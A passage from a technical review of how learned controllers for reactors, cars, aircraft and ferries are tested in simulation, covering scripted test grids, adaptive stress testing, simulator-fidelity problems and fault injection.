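The advice kept the reactor within the limit, but 150% was the highest speed available. A fixed rule to run the healthy pump at full speed would have worked just as well, and a single script isn't enough to show whether NAMAC is better than that rule. The researchers also paused the simulator while NAMAC calculated and assumed that sensor errors were negligible. To isolate the networks' errors, they used the same program, GOTHIC, to generate the training data and to simulate the plant, so the test could not reveal errors in GOTHIC's physics.

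### Faster and slower failures

Lin and colleagues then made the pump lose speed up to ten times faster or slower than in training. For each run, they compared NAMAC's prediction of whether the fuel would stay below the limit with what happened in the simulator. They treat "safe" as the positive result, so a false positive in their tables is an unsafe state that NAMAC classified as safe. In most alarm systems, a false positive is the opposite error, a warning when nothing is wrong.

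When the pump slowed at the training rate, NAMAC classified every outcome correctly, even when the final speed and duration differed from those in training. In slower failures, it classified a small share of the safe states as unsafe, which might lead the operator to shut down unnecessarily. Its most dangerous errors came in faster failures, the most severe accidents, where it classified a significant share of the unsafe states as safe. All the training accidents had developed at one rate, so the training data included no examples of fuel heating up more quickly.

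In *Digital-Twin-Based Improvements to Diagnosis, Prognosis, Strategy Assessment, and Discrepancy Checking*, Lin, Athe and colleagues (2021) tried to widen the range. They generated about 12,000 runs with pump failures of many sizes and switched to recurrent networks, which take in a sequence of recent readings instead of only the latest ones. They trained both types of network on a pump running at 50% and tested them on failures of 25% and 75%. The older type's mean squared error in estimating temperatures rose from 2.57 to 18.96 and 23.33, while the recurrent network's went from 1.94 to 4.93 and 1.41.

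They then tested the whole system on 46 pump failures that differed in speed and size. Prediction errors grew sharply when the pump lost all its torque (turning force) or lost torque faster than 5% per second. The researchers attributed this to strongly nonlinear behaviour in the simulated plant when one pump is much weaker than the other, including sodium flowing backwards through the weaker pump.

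NAMAC needs values for when the pump failure will end and how much torque will remain. On a real plant, it would have to work these out from the sensors, but in these tests the researchers supplied assumed values.

### The discrepancy checker

NAMAC has a fallback called the discrepancy checker. After an operator follows a recommendation, the checker compares the predicted course of the accident with its actual course. If the gap exceeds a set limit, the checker no longer treats the networks as reliable and calls for a scram.

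Lin and colleagues switched the checker off for the tests on faster and slower pump failures, so those results apply only to the networks. They state that the checker would detect the false positives and recommend a shutdown, but those tests provide no evidence for this.

The 2021 version calls for a scram if the average error in either reactor power or peak fuel temperature exceeds 10% of that quantity's starting value. In one ordinary run, both errors were below 1%. Three of the 46 pump failures exceeded the limit, and all three involved a total loss of torque at 10% per second.

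Lin and colleagues chose the 10% limit only for demonstration, and it is loose. The fuel normally runs at about 606°C, so 10% is about 61°C, while the safety limit is only 79°C above normal. In the 2020 accident, NAMAC predicted a peak of 664.1°C. If the healthy pump had failed to speed up as commanded, the fuel would have reached 698.8°C, less than 35°C above the prediction. The temperature check would not have reacted, even though the fuel was over its safety limit, but the power check might have.

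The checks can also come too late. In the 2021 demonstration, the first check came 90 seconds after the pump began to fail. In the 2020 accident, the fuel reached its peak temperature after 53.5 seconds when nobody intervened. Lin describes a schedule with a first check after 40 seconds and another every 50 seconds, which still leaves long gaps in a fast accident. Because no sensor measures the fuel temperature, the checker has to compare one network's estimate with another network's prediction. If both networks were trained on the same simulations, an unfamiliar accident can cause errors in both.

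The checker also monitors predictions rather than decisions. Lin found that 96% of the 46 cases met the requirement for accurate predictions, but only 67% met the requirement for the decision score. That score compares the reward NAMAC expected from its recommendation with the reward it got. The scoring scheme may be part of the reason for the gap. A fuel temperature just under 615°C earns five points per second and a temperature just over it earns one, so a tiny prediction error can change the score fivefold.

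The later paper *Trustworthiness Modeling and Evaluation for a Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System* (Wang, Lin and Dinh, 2024) addresses how far to trust NAMAC's advice. *Using Generative AI to Implement the Discrepancy Checker* (2024) applies a large language model to the checker.

### A stunt turn on a grid of 1,152 runs

In a J-turn, a car reverses at speed, spins 180 degrees and drives on forwards in the same direction. Engineers study it as a last resort for avoiding a collision when it is too late to brake. In *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026) tested a learned controller for this manoeuvre in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator.

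The controller, G-Maneuver, divides the turn into five phases, each with fixed steering, throttle, brake and gear commands. Its performance depends mostly on when it switches between phases. The two most important learned thresholds are the reverse speed at which the car starts to steer and the heading change at which it starts to counter-steer. The reported success rate was 90.11% on dry asphalt from a single starting condition.

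Chandra Shekar and colleagues argue that a test should vary physical conditions that were fixed during training and use criteria that were not in the training objective. They follow the logic of ISO 21448, a car-safety standard for hazards that arise when a system performs badly even though nothing has broken. Their hazard analysis links each hazard to something the tester can measure and something the tester can vary.

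| Danger | Mistake by the controller | Measured | Varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car turns too little or too far | Switches phase too early or too late | Heading change | Both thresholds, starting state |
| The tyres reach their friction limit | Demands too much steering | Peak sideways acceleration | Weather and road friction |
| The spin becomes uncontrollable | Lets the rotation grow too fast | Peak rotation rate | Reverse-speed threshold, steering |
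| The body rolls too far | Shifts too much weight to one side | Peak roll angle | Reverse-speed threshold, road friction |

The grid covered every combination of four kinds of weather, day or night, four waiting times before the manoeuvre, four reverse-speed thresholds, three heading thresholds and three lengths of recording after the manoeuvre, 1,152 runs in all. The recording length shouldn't affect the turn, so varying it served as a check on the test setup.

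The check worked, as acceptance was 16.8% by day and 17.0% at night and hardly changed with the length of the recording. The grid therefore contains only 192 physically different conditions, each repeated six times, so the results come from less varied conditions than the number of runs suggests.

### Two criteria and a misleading score

G-Maneuver's training objective penalised collisions, jerky motion and error in the final heading, so a car that was still sliding sideways could score well if it pointed the right way at the end.

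To pass the new test, a run had to meet two criteria. For completion, the car had to turn between 170 and 190 degrees while the controller was active. For recoverability, it had to be settled when the controller handed over. This meant that throughout the last half second before the handover, the car rotated at no more than 20 degrees per second and its sideslip, the angle between where it pointed and where it was going, did not exceed 15 degrees.

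Of the 1,152 runs, 215 met the completion criterion. Of the rest, 666 turned too little, including 299 that turned less than 30 degrees, and 271 turned too far. The recoverability criterion excluded only 20 of the 215 completed runs, though it would have excluded more if more cars had completed the turn. The remaining 195 runs, or 16.9% of all runs, met both criteria.

Neither criterion limits sideways acceleration or roll, although the hazard analysis includes both. A run could therefore pass while exceeding a safe value for either. The researchers recorded the two measurements to show how violent each run was.

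The simulator's test software had its own score, which allowed an error of 25 degrees instead of 10 and counted any rotation after the controller had handed over. It also rejected every run with a collision flag. Although it was looser about the turn, it passed only 156 runs, compared with 195 under the new criteria. Only 80 of those 156 runs met the new criteria. It rejected 115 runs that did meet them, 73 of them because resetting the scene had set off a false collision flag.

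The two scores also ranked different settings highest. The old score's best settings were a reverse speed of 18 metres per second and a heading threshold of 105 degrees, with 54.2% success. Under the new criteria, all 96 runs with those settings failed. The cars typically turned 158 degrees under control and coasted through the rest of the turn. A turn of 158 degrees would have passed under the wider tolerance alone. An engineer using the old score to tune the controller would have chosen these settings.

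### Reasons for the drop from 90% to 17%

Chandra Shekar and colleagues attribute almost all of the drop to the test conditions and conclude that the policy is unreliable in conditions that weren't part of its development. Their grid supports a narrower conclusion, because they varied the controller as well as the conditions.

The two switching thresholds are part of what G-Maneuver learned. Changing them produces a different controller, so the 16.9% pass rate is an average over twelve versions. Six failed every run, while the best passed 56.2%. The researchers don't identify which version is closest to the trained one. The results do show that the timing has little room for error. They also show that the thresholds interact, which testing one at a time would have missed. At a reverse speed of 10 metres per second, all three heading thresholds worked some of the time, but at 6 metres per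 second only the lowest did.

The waiting time had an even clearer effect. All 288 runs that began half a second after the simulator placed the car in the scene failed, probably because the car was still settling on its suspension. A real car can also be unsettled when it starts a manoeuvre, for example after a bump, but not because it was placed on the road half a second earlier. Without these runs, acceptance rises to 195 out of 864, or 22.6%. For the best pair of thresholds, it rises from 54 out of 96 to 54 out of 72, or 75%, which is much closer to the original 90%.

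The evidence on weather is weaker still. Acceptance was about 20% in clear and cloudy conditions, 23% in rain and 5% in fog. Rain cut road friction by a third but didn't lower acceptance. Fog barely reduced friction, but the cars in the fog runs were already moving when the manoeuvre began, so the tests can't separate the effect of fog from that of the moving start.

The drop that Beja-Battais and colleagues found when they changed the power demand on their reactor networks is easier to interpret than the J-turn results. The networks stayed the same and a safe course of action existed in every run, so the drop reflects a weakness in the networks. Nobody checked whether a successful turn was possible in each of the 192 J-turn conditions.

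The reactor study also covered far more operating time. Its 675 runs of 48 hours add up to about 3.7 years of simulated operation for each network. A program generated the demand, so no one had to write each case by hand. *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* instead reported a median error, which summarizes typical performance well, but half the runs could be much worse without changing it. Counting the runs that break a fixed limit is more informative about accidents.

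### How much of the grid to run

A grid of six parameters with ten values each requires a million runs, so testers often run only part of the grid and report how much they covered.

Chandra Shekar and colleagues compared one such shortcut with their full results. The search began at the corners of the grid, where every parameter has its lowest or highest value. Wherever one run passed and another along the same line failed, it tested the point halfway between them, and repeated this until it located the boundary. It then tested some points in the middle of the grid and explored outwards from every pass.

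The shortcut used 631 runs, 54.8% of the grid, and found 181 of the 195 accepted runs. The 14 it missed came from two pairs of thresholds that rarely worked, 12 from one and 2 from the other. This mattered little here, since nobody would choose those settings. But for a controller that nearly always passes, the small isolated regions would be failures, and the same search could miss them just as easily.

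One common coverage measure is the share of each parameter's values that appear in at least one run. The shortcut scored 100% on this measure with almost half the grid untested. Four well-chosen runs would also score 100%, because no parameter has more than four values. A stricter measure is the share of the boundary between passing and failing that the tests found. The shortcut scored 92.8% on this one, but calculating the score requires running the full grid, which the shortcut is meant to avoid.

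Even a full grid leaves gaps between its values. The J-turn tests used reverse speeds of 6, 10, 14 and 18 metres per second. The controller did best at 10 and almost never succeeded at 14, but the tests don't show where between those two speeds it stops working.

### Two turns in a real car

The researchers also performed two J-turns in an empty car park with a Mini Cooper S fitted with a steering robot. A failed turn could roll the car over, so they used the simulation to choose a low reverse speed, about 6 metres per second, at which it predicted the car could complete the turn safely.

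The car turned 179.3 and 170.7 degrees, both within the tolerance, though the second only barely. Neither run became unstable. This is encouraging for the settings tested, but there were only two runs, and both came from a region where the simulator predicted success. They can't show whether the hundreds of simulated failures would also happen on a real road.

Peak sideslip was also close, at 87.6 degrees in the real car and about 85 in the simulator, but this adds little to the evidence from the heading. The car had no sideslip sensor, so the researchers calculated sideslip from the heading by assuming that the car kept moving in a straight line. Under that assumption, any turn of 180 degrees passes through a sideslip of 90 degrees.

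In the simulator, sideways acceleration reached about 4.9 g, which no tyre can produce on asphalt. The real car peaked at 1.55 and 4.88 metres per second squared in its two turns, or at most 0.5 g. Some difference was to be expected, because the real car was moving at less than half the simulated car's speed.

Roll provides stronger evidence of a fault in the simulator. A car that accelerates harder sideways should lean more, but the simulated cars leaned only about a quarter of a degree, compared with 2.63 and 1.94 degrees for the real car. The researchers suspect that the simulated suspension is too stiff.

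This also casts doubt on the earlier results. If the simulated tyres can exceed their friction limit, lower friction may have too little effect, which could explain why rain did no harm. A suspension fault could also have contributed to the failures after the half-second wait. The researchers trust the simulator's heading changes but not its forces or roll angles. However, tyre forces turn the car, so the simulated headings may also be wrong in conditions that nobody has tried on a real road.

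### Accidents nobody listed

A scripted test gives direct evidence about the accidents on its list, but much weaker evidence about any others. An engineer can repeat the test after every software update, compare two controllers on identical cases and explain each case to a regulator.

Some gaps come from the model behind the hazard analysis. Chandra Shekar and colleagues derived their list from a simple model of a car moving on a flat surface, which they acknowledge excludes actuator faults, engine limits, sensor errors and other road users. Even a careful analysis of a model without sensors won't reveal sensor faults.

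Other gaps come from simplifying the accident. EBR-II's pumps jammed for various reasons, including sodium oxide that built up during long shutdowns. The NAMAC scripts represent pump failures as a straight-line loss of speed or torque. In one of the 2021 examples, the simulated torque fell faster than the straight line assumed in NAMAC.

Combinations of faults are the hardest to cover. The main NAMAC accident tests used accurate sensors, but Lin and colleagues separately tested two types of temperature-estimating network, a recurrent one and an older type, with noisy readings. Random noise of 0.1%, or about 0.4°C, on the core outlet thermometer raised the recurrent network's mean squared error on the training scenarios from 1.94 to 192.76. The older network's error rose only from 2.57 to 3.10, though noise on the inlet thermometers affected it more. The researchers still chose the recurrent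 network, partly because it had handled sensor drift and noise in other tests that used four measurements.

The network that coped better with unfamiliar pump failures was far more sensitive to slight noise in one thermometer. A test grid that varies only the pump failure would favour that network without exposing this weakness. Thermometer noise is easy to add to the grid once someone has thought of it. An automated search can find harmful combinations that no expert would have scripted, but only among the kinds of disturbance its designer included.

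## Searching the simulator for failures

An automated search uses the result of each run to choose the next one. The simplest kind treats all the disturbances in a run as one list of numbers. An optimisation program changes some of these numbers, runs the simulator again and usually keeps the changes if they shrink the margin by which the run passes. Once the margin falls below zero, the program has found a failure.

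Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, point out that such programs ignore the order of events, although an early disturbance can change which later disturbances matter. The programs also look for the failure with the worst margin rather than the most likely one. Almost no controller can avoid an oncoming car that swerves into the wrong lane at the last moment, so engineers learn little from that crash.

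Another method grows a tree of plant states towards randomly chosen targets. At each stage, it must find the state in the tree closest to the target, but there is no obvious way to weigh a gap of ten degrees against a valve that is 10% further open. It also needs the plant's full state, which many simulators do not expose.

### A reward for likely failures

Adaptive stress testing, which Lee and several of the same colleagues introduced in 2015, looks for the most likely failure. A second learning algorithm, the adversary, chooses the disturbance at every time step, while the controller under test stays fixed. The adversary learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward over a run:

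total reward = Σ log p(xₜ|sₜ) − penalty

Here p(xₜ|sₜ) is the probability, under the disturbance model, of disturbance xₜ when the simulator is in state sₜ. The penalty is zero if the run ends in failure. Otherwise, it grows with the miss distance d, which measures how close the run came to failing. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) uses the penalty α + βd, with both constants very large so that the adversary prioritizes finding a failure over keeping the disturbances likely. The sum of the log probabilities is the log of their product, so the failure with the highest reward is the most likely one.

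Suppose a run of the cooling loop has three steps. At each step, the adversary can choose normal operation (probability 0.90), a thermometer that reads low (0.09) or a weak pump (0.01). The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −0.11, −2.41 and −4.61. With α = 100 and β = 10 per degree, four possible runs score as follows.

| Disturbances | Peak fuel temperature | Sum of logarithms | Penalty | Total reward |
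|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, normal, normal | 40 degrees below limit | −0.3 | 500 | −500.3 |
| Low thermometer, weak pump, normal | 4 degrees below limit | −7.1 | 140 | −147.1 |
| Weak pump, weak pump, weak pump | Over limit | −13.8 | 0 | −13.8 |
| Low thermometer, weak pump, weak pump | Over limit | −11.6 | 0 | −11.6 |

The second run passes but scores better than the first because it comes closer to the limit. This teaches the adversary to explore similar runs. Both failures score far better than either pass. The last run scores highest because it is the more likely of the two failures, with a probability of 9 in a million compared with 1 in a million for the run above it.

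If the penalty were too small, for example with α = 0 and β = 0.1, the uneventful first run would score −4.3, higher than both failures. The adversary would then learn not to disturb the plant.

### Tree search and deep reinforcement learning

Tree search keeps a branching record of the disturbances it has tried. In the cooling loop, the first branches are the options for the first step, and each leads to further branches for the second. On each new run, the program follows the branch with the highest value of

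Q + c√(ln N/n)

where Q is the average reward that earlier runs collected after taking the branch, N is the number of visits to the branching point, n is the number of times the program has taken this branch and c is a constant. The second term favours branches with few runs. Suppose that after 20 visits, the thermometer branch has 15 runs and an average of −60, while the pump branch has 5 runs and an average of −80. With c = 100, their values are −15.3 and −2.6, so the program tries the pump branch next despite its lower average. When a run reaches a point that isn't in the record, the program adds it and picks the remaining disturbances at random.

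Sensor noise can take infinitely many values, so a program that always drew a new one could never determine how good any of them was. Lee and colleagues therefore limit the number of branches at each point to about 0.5 × N^0.85 after N visits, or roughly 25 branches after 100 visits.

In deep reinforcement learning, the adversary is a neural network that observes the simulation and chooses a disturbance. After each batch of runs, the training algorithm adjusts the network to favour the choices that earned more reward. This usually takes more runs than tree search, but the trained network can also handle starting conditions that were not in its training. If the adversary cannot observe the simulator's full state, a recurrent network can make up for some of the missing information.

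### Control through the random seed

Some simulators don't let the tester set the disturbances directly. The software that Lee and colleagues tested came as a compiled program with a hidden internal state, so they controlled the seed instead, the starting value from which a computer generates its random numbers. At each step, the adversary picks a seed and the simulator uses it to draw a disturbance from the disturbance model. The simulator then returns the probability of that disturbance, the miss distance and whether the run has failed.

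The same list of seeds always produces the same run, so tree search can return to any earlier point by restarting the simulator and replaying the seeds that led there. Unlike multilevel splitting, it doesn't need to save the simulator's state.

Neighbouring seeds produce unrelated disturbances, so the adversary can't make a promising disturbance slightly stronger. It can only choose among random draws, which will almost never include a sensor error that occurs once in a million steps. The method is therefore better at finding unlucky sequences of fairly ordinary disturbances than single extreme ones.

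### Near-collisions between aircraft

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. ACAS X is not a neural network. A run counted as a failure if it ended in a near-collision, defined by the same distance limits as in Corso and colleagues' aircraft example. The adversary controlled how the pilots flew when they had no instruction to follow. The simulated sensors had no noise, and the pilots always obeyed instructions, responding five seconds after the first and three seconds after any later one.

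Tree search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft, using 2,000 runs per encounter. Plain random sampling found none in the same computing time. In encounters between three aircraft, tree search found near-collisions in 25 of 100, using 1,000 runs per encounter. These figures are not failure rates, because the researchers chose starting positions likely to lead to a near-collision and the adversary then tried to cause one. In a separate set of about six million simulated two-aircraft encounters, a later version of ACAS X had a near-collision probability of 1.7 in 10,000.

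The individual failures were more useful than the totals. In one, the system issued an instruction to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude before the pilot reacted, so the climb began from below the other aircraft. In several three-aircraft encounters, every aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two, and the system gave all three the same climb rate to follow. The developers already knew that coordinating aircraft in pairs could cause this and were working on the problem.

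The same method can compare two systems. As Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues explain in *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, the adversary sends the same seeds to two simulators and gets the highest reward when one system fails and the other doesn't. In the 2020 study, a search of 2,700 encounters found 28 runs in which ACAS X failed and its predecessor, TCAS, did not. A second search found 39 runs in which only TCAS failed. These runs came from 10 encounters for ACAS X and 22 for TCAS, which is a better comparison because up to ten runs could come from the same encounter.

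### An aircraft that steers by camera

Julian and colleagues tested a neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft in a flight simulator. Once a second, the network received a camera image reduced to 128 grey pixels and produced a rudder command. In 400 ordinary runs, the aircraft was within about a metre of the centreline after 20 seconds. A run failed if the aircraft strayed more than 10 metres from the centreline.

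The adversary chose only which way to push the rudder and how much any pixel could change. Marabou, a program for verifying neural networks, then calculated the image change within that limit that would turn the rudder furthest in the chosen direction. An adversary that set each pixel separately would have had far too many options.

When pixels could change by up to 2.7% of the full brightness range, the search found no failure. At 2.8%, it found a sequence of 26 altered images that took the aircraft off the taxiway, and at 4% it needed only 11. At 3.5%, pushing the aircraft steadily to one side did not take it off the taxiway, but the search found that a right turn followed by a sharp left turn did. The researchers also tried 5,000 random changes of up to 3.5% at each step and kept the most effective, but the aircraft never went more than 5 metres off the centreline.

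The network was easiest to mislead when the aircraft crossed the centreline in a gap between two painted dashes. When the researchers repeated the attack from other starting points, the aircraft reached the taxiway's edge only if it crossed at a gap. Engineers can respond by, for example, adding more images of gaps to the training data.

It is harder to say how likely these failures are. The disturbance model depends only on the size of the largest pixel change, so it gives a pattern designed to fool the network the same likelihood as random specks of the same size. The random trials suggest that such patterns are much rarer. The published scores also imply a standard deviation of 1%, which makes each 4% change a four-standard-deviation event. The sequence of 11 such changes still scored best in the study, because every extra step lowers the total score.

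Tree search took 1 to 6 hours, while deep Q-learning, a form of deep reinforcement learning, took 24 to 36 hours. Tree search found higher-scoring failures when the adversary had two or four options per step, but deep Q-learning did better with six.

### An adversary at the helm

In *Green Urban Mobility with Autonomous Electric Ferries*, Vatle, Eriksen and Mengshoel tested the collision-avoidance software of milliAmpere 2, a small passenger ferry that made trial crossings of a canal in Trondheim, Norway, in 2022. The software is conventional and changes the ferry's speed but not its course. The adversary steered another vessel and added noise to the ferry's estimate of that vessel's position.

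When the adversary controlled only the seed, 4,035 of 50,000 runs failed, or about 8.1%. When it set the disturbances directly, 4,493 failed, or 9.0%. In this case, hiding the simulator's internals only slightly reduced the number of failures the search found.

Neither percentage measures how often the ferry would crash in service, because the other vessel was steered to hit it. The study also counted a collision whenever the ferry entered a zone extending 22.5 to 32.5 metres from the other vessel. The zone allowed for the size of both vessels plus a safety margin, so some of these collisions may have been close passes.

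### Choosing when reactor components fail

In *Inferring Severe Accident Scenarios in Nuclear Power Plants with Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2023), the adversary decides when equipment breaks. The simulated accident begins when a reactor loses the water that cools its safety equipment. At each step, the adversary can disable one of six components (a heat exchanger, the containment spray and four sets of pumps) or do nothing.

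The researchers trained the adversary on a fast approximate model of the plant, then ran the resulting accidents in MAAP, an established program for analysing reactor accidents. They tried two rewards: one for an early jump in coolant pressure, which tends to accompany a rupture of the reactor vessel, and one for a rapid rise to the core temperature at which operators switch to severe-accident procedures.

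The two rewards led to very different accidents. With the pressure reward, the high-pressure injection pump failed after 15 hours and the water level fell below the top of the core after 22.2 hours. With the temperature reward, the pump failed after one hour and the water level fell below the top of the core after 8.1 hours. Emergency measures kept the vessel intact in both accidents.

Neither reward included the probability of the component failures, so the adversaries searched for severe accidents whether or not they were likely. Song and colleagues generated 1,000 accidents with each trained adversary, then built the final scenarios by taking the most common failure time for each component separately. The adversary may therefore never have chosen those six times together. These tests did not include a learned controller. An adversary of this kind could test one, but engineers would first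 have to decide which sort of accident to reward.

### From a cheap simulator to an expensive one

Both solvers need thousands of runs, which may be too many for a high-fidelity simulator. The backward algorithm reduces the number by starting from a failure found in a simulator that needs less computation. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer, 2021) applies it in four stages.

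1. The adversary finds a failure in the cheap simulator.
2. The expensive simulator starts from a point near the end of that run, a few steps before the failure. The adversary trains from there until it causes a failure again.
3. The starting point moves a few steps earlier and training resumes. The adversary already knows how to finish the run, so it has only a few new steps to learn.
4. This continues until the adversary can cause the failure from the beginning.

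The adversary can depart from the original run to adapt to differences between the two simulators. Some failures occur only because the low-fidelity simulator is inaccurate. If the starting point moves back five times in a row without a failure, the algorithm assumes the original failure was one of these and discards the run. The early attempts last only a few steps, so many rejections take little compute.

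Koren and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car approaching a pedestrian at a crossing. A simple rule-based model controlled the car. They compared four pairs of simulators and counted the steps until the first failure.

| What the cheap simulator simplified | Cheap steps | Expensive steps, direct search | Expensive steps, backward algorithm | Same, reusing the trained adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
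| Time steps of 0.5 seconds instead of 0.1 | 25,600 | 44,800 | 19,760 | 15,230 |
| Values rounded to one decimal place | 57,200 | 46,800 | 13,320 | 2,840 |
| No filtering of noisy measurements | 112,000 | 44,800 | 18,600 | 2,750 |
| No simulated laser scanner | 100,000 | 135,000 | 6,330 | Not possible |

The backward algorithm with a new adversary needed 4.7% to 44.1% as many high-fidelity simulator steps as direct search. Reusing the adversary from the low-fidelity simulator required even fewer in these tests, but in other trials it found no failure when a new adversary found one.

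The total saving depends on how much computation the low-fidelity steps take. With unfiltered measurements, even the best result saves nothing if a low-fidelity step takes more than about 38% as much computation as a high-fidelity one. The first three "high-fidelity" simulators were simple programs, and each differed from its low-fidelity counterpart in only one respect. A more realistic trial used DriveSim, NVIDIA's high-fidelity driving simulator. The algorithm found a failure in 4,060 steps, which took 10 hours, or about nine seconds per step. The researchers did not run a direct search in DriveSim for comparison.

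Koren and colleagues acknowledge that the method could miss failures with no close equivalent in the cheap simulator.

### Predicting which runs will fail

Another way to save simulator runs is to train a surrogate model to predict failures from the starting conditions, as Uesato and colleagues did. Testers often train the surrogate on test results from a different controller that has already been tested many times, so its predictions may be wrong for the new controller. The tester may then waste runs on safe conditions or miss a dangerous one.

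Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, correct the surrogate during testing. Most runs start from conditions that the surrogate predicts are dangerous, and a fixed share start from conditions drawn at their natural rates. After each batch, they retrain the surrogate on the new results. When they can do only a few runs, they instead adjust the weights in a combination of simpler models. They report that this finds failures more efficiently than testing with a fixed surrogate.

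Yang and colleagues also note that the natural draws will eventually reach every kind of failure. But as with importance sampling, finding a rare failure that the surrogate misses could take millions of runs.

### Crashes that a careful driver would avoid

An adversary that controls other vehicles can cause crashes that no driver could prevent, and these can't be used to judge the controller. Vatle and colleagues ran into this problem when most of the failures they found involved another vessel ramming the stationary ferry. They changed the failure criterion to count only collisions in which the ferry was moving. Even then, in one of the failures they describe in detail, a vessel turned sharply towards the ferry seven seconds before impact.

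The likelihood term in the reward partly remedies this by penalising reckless manoeuvres. But the penalty for not crashing is much larger, so an adversary that can't find a plausible crash will produce an implausible one.

In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) replay each simulated crash with a reference model of a careful and competent driver, a standard from United Nations rules on automated driving. They count the crash against the tested vehicle if the reference driver would have avoided it. They also train the adversary to produce such crashes.

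Under the main model of a reference driver, 88.7% of the crashes in simulated city traffic were attributable to the tested vehicle, which used a learned planner. This was about twice the share for the best of three other crash generators. The share depends on how the reference driver is assumed to react and brake, and two alternative models gave 79.7% and 97.1%. Under all three models, the vehicle should have avoided 73.8% of the crashes, and 2.2% were unavoidable.

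These percentages cover only crashes that the adversary produced, so they don't measure how often the vehicle would be responsible for a crash in real traffic. The share is high partly because the researchers trained the adversary towards that standard. At roundabouts, where they used the same adversary without retraining it, the share fell to 57.5%. Xiao and colleagues suggest that it fell because a reference driver who can only brake has fewer ways to avoid a vehicle approaching from the side.

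### Repeated failures and simulator errors

Thousands of failures may all have the same cause. The reward doesn't encourage the adversary to look for a second weakness once it has found one that scores well, as the repeated ramming of the ferry shows. Vatle and colleagues' count of 4,035 failures therefore doesn't indicate how many different problems the software has. Lee and colleagues searched from 100 separate starting positions, sorted the failures into groups by hand, and found several distinct causes. Engineers can also fix the first weakness, or exclude it from the failure criterion, and search again.

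An adversary may also exploit mistakes in the simulator, because it gets the same reward for a failure that could never really happen as for a realistic one. In some of the near-collisions that Lee and colleagues found, a pilot suddenly climbed or dived towards a passing aircraft. The researchers think this is even rarer than their disturbance model predicts. A real ACAS X alerts pilots to nearby traffic well before it gives an instruction, but the simulator left out the effect of those alerts.

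Repeating a failure in a second simulator rules out some simulator errors, but not those that both simulators share. In the J-turn tests, the simulated car reached a sideways acceleration that no real tyre could produce. An adversary rewarded for making a car skid would probably find such a fault quickly. Finding it would be of some use to the simulator's developers, but the engineers testing the controller have to check whether the simulator caused each failure before they change anything.

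### When the search finds nothing

Lee and colleagues found no near-collision in 82 of their 100 two-aircraft encounters. They say it is uncertain whether no near-collision was possible in those 82 or the search missed one.

Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) encountered both situations in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*. They joined separate simulators of a ship's engine, rudder, autopilot and other parts, each a sealed program that exposed only its inputs and outputs. They tested a simple rule-based collision-avoidance system whose known weakness was that it could respond to only one ship at a time. The adversary steered two other ships by setting up to five new waypoints for each. To keep the ships' routes plausible, the researchers limited each turn to 30 degrees and rewarded smooth courses.

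They trained the adversary with three different algorithms, five times each, and tested it on the 100 traffic situations it had trained on. On average, the adversary caused collisions in 66.8% of the situations with a recurrent network, 65.2% with a similar network without memory, and 51.8% with soft actor-critic. The gap between the first two is too small to show that memory helped, as the network without memory did better in three of the five pairs of runs. Each training run took about five to eight days on 64 processor cores.

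In two of the situations the researchers examined closely, all three algorithms failed to cause a collision because the other ships were too slow, too far away or on the wrong course to reach the tested ship. In another, the two better algorithms found no collision, but soft actor-critic caused one with a wide approach and a sharp turn. A tester who used only one of the better algorithms might have considered that situation safe.

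Sitorus and colleagues then changed the collision-avoidance system so that it turned to port instead of starboard. The recurrent adversary had caused collisions in 68 of the 100 situations with the old version, but did so in only 19 with the new one. After further training against both versions, it caused collisions in 55 situations with each version. Most of the apparent improvement came from testing the new version with an adversary trained to defeat the old one.

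## Injecting faults into actuators, computers and links

In fault injection, a tester deliberately makes a component fail during a run. The component may be an actuator (such as a pump or rudder), the computer that runs the controller, or a link that carries messages between them. Testers also inject faults into sensors, which then send the controller wrong values.

### Describing a fault

A tester has to specify where the fault occurs, what type it is, when it starts, how long it lasts and how large it is. In the cooling loop, for example, the pump command might stick at 60% for 90 seconds, starting one minute into the run. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a similar description for faults in a self-driving car's high-level commands, such as an instruction that skips a checkpoint. These faults start when a condition is met instead of at a set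 time. Many begin near decision points or the edges of restricted zones, where they are likely to matter.

Most actuator faults fit one of four models. Here u(t) is the controller's command at time t, and in the example, the command is 80% pump speed.

| Fault | What the actuator does | Cooling-loop example |
|---|---|---|
| Stuck | Holds a constant value | Pump stays at 60% |
| Lost | Receives no command, so it keeps the last one or goes to a preset value | Pump coasts to a stop |
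| Delayed | Follows u(t − d) | Pump follows the command from five seconds ago |
| Weakened | Delivers (1 − L)·u(t) + b | With L = 0.25 and b = 0, pump delivers 60% |

In the last row, the actuator has lost a fraction L of its effect, and b is a constant error. Spacecraft engineers use this model for reaction wheels, the spinning wheels that turn a spacecraft, according to *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (2026).

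Testers usually model faults in computation as bit flips, in which a 0 in the processor turns into a 1 or the reverse. A stray particle of radiation can cause one. The effect depends on which bit flips. If a pump speed of 84% is stored as a standard 32-bit number, flipping the lowest bit changes it by less than 0.00001. Flipping one of the bits that set the number's scale changes it to 42, and flipping another changes it to 336. Flipping the sign bit gives −84. If the software limits commands to between 0 and 100%, 336 becomes full speed and −84 stops the pump.

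Messages on a link can arrive late, out of order or not at all. A receiver often reuses the last message when the next one is missing, so several dropped commands in a row have the same effect as a short stuck fault.

### A stuck pump command in the cooling loop

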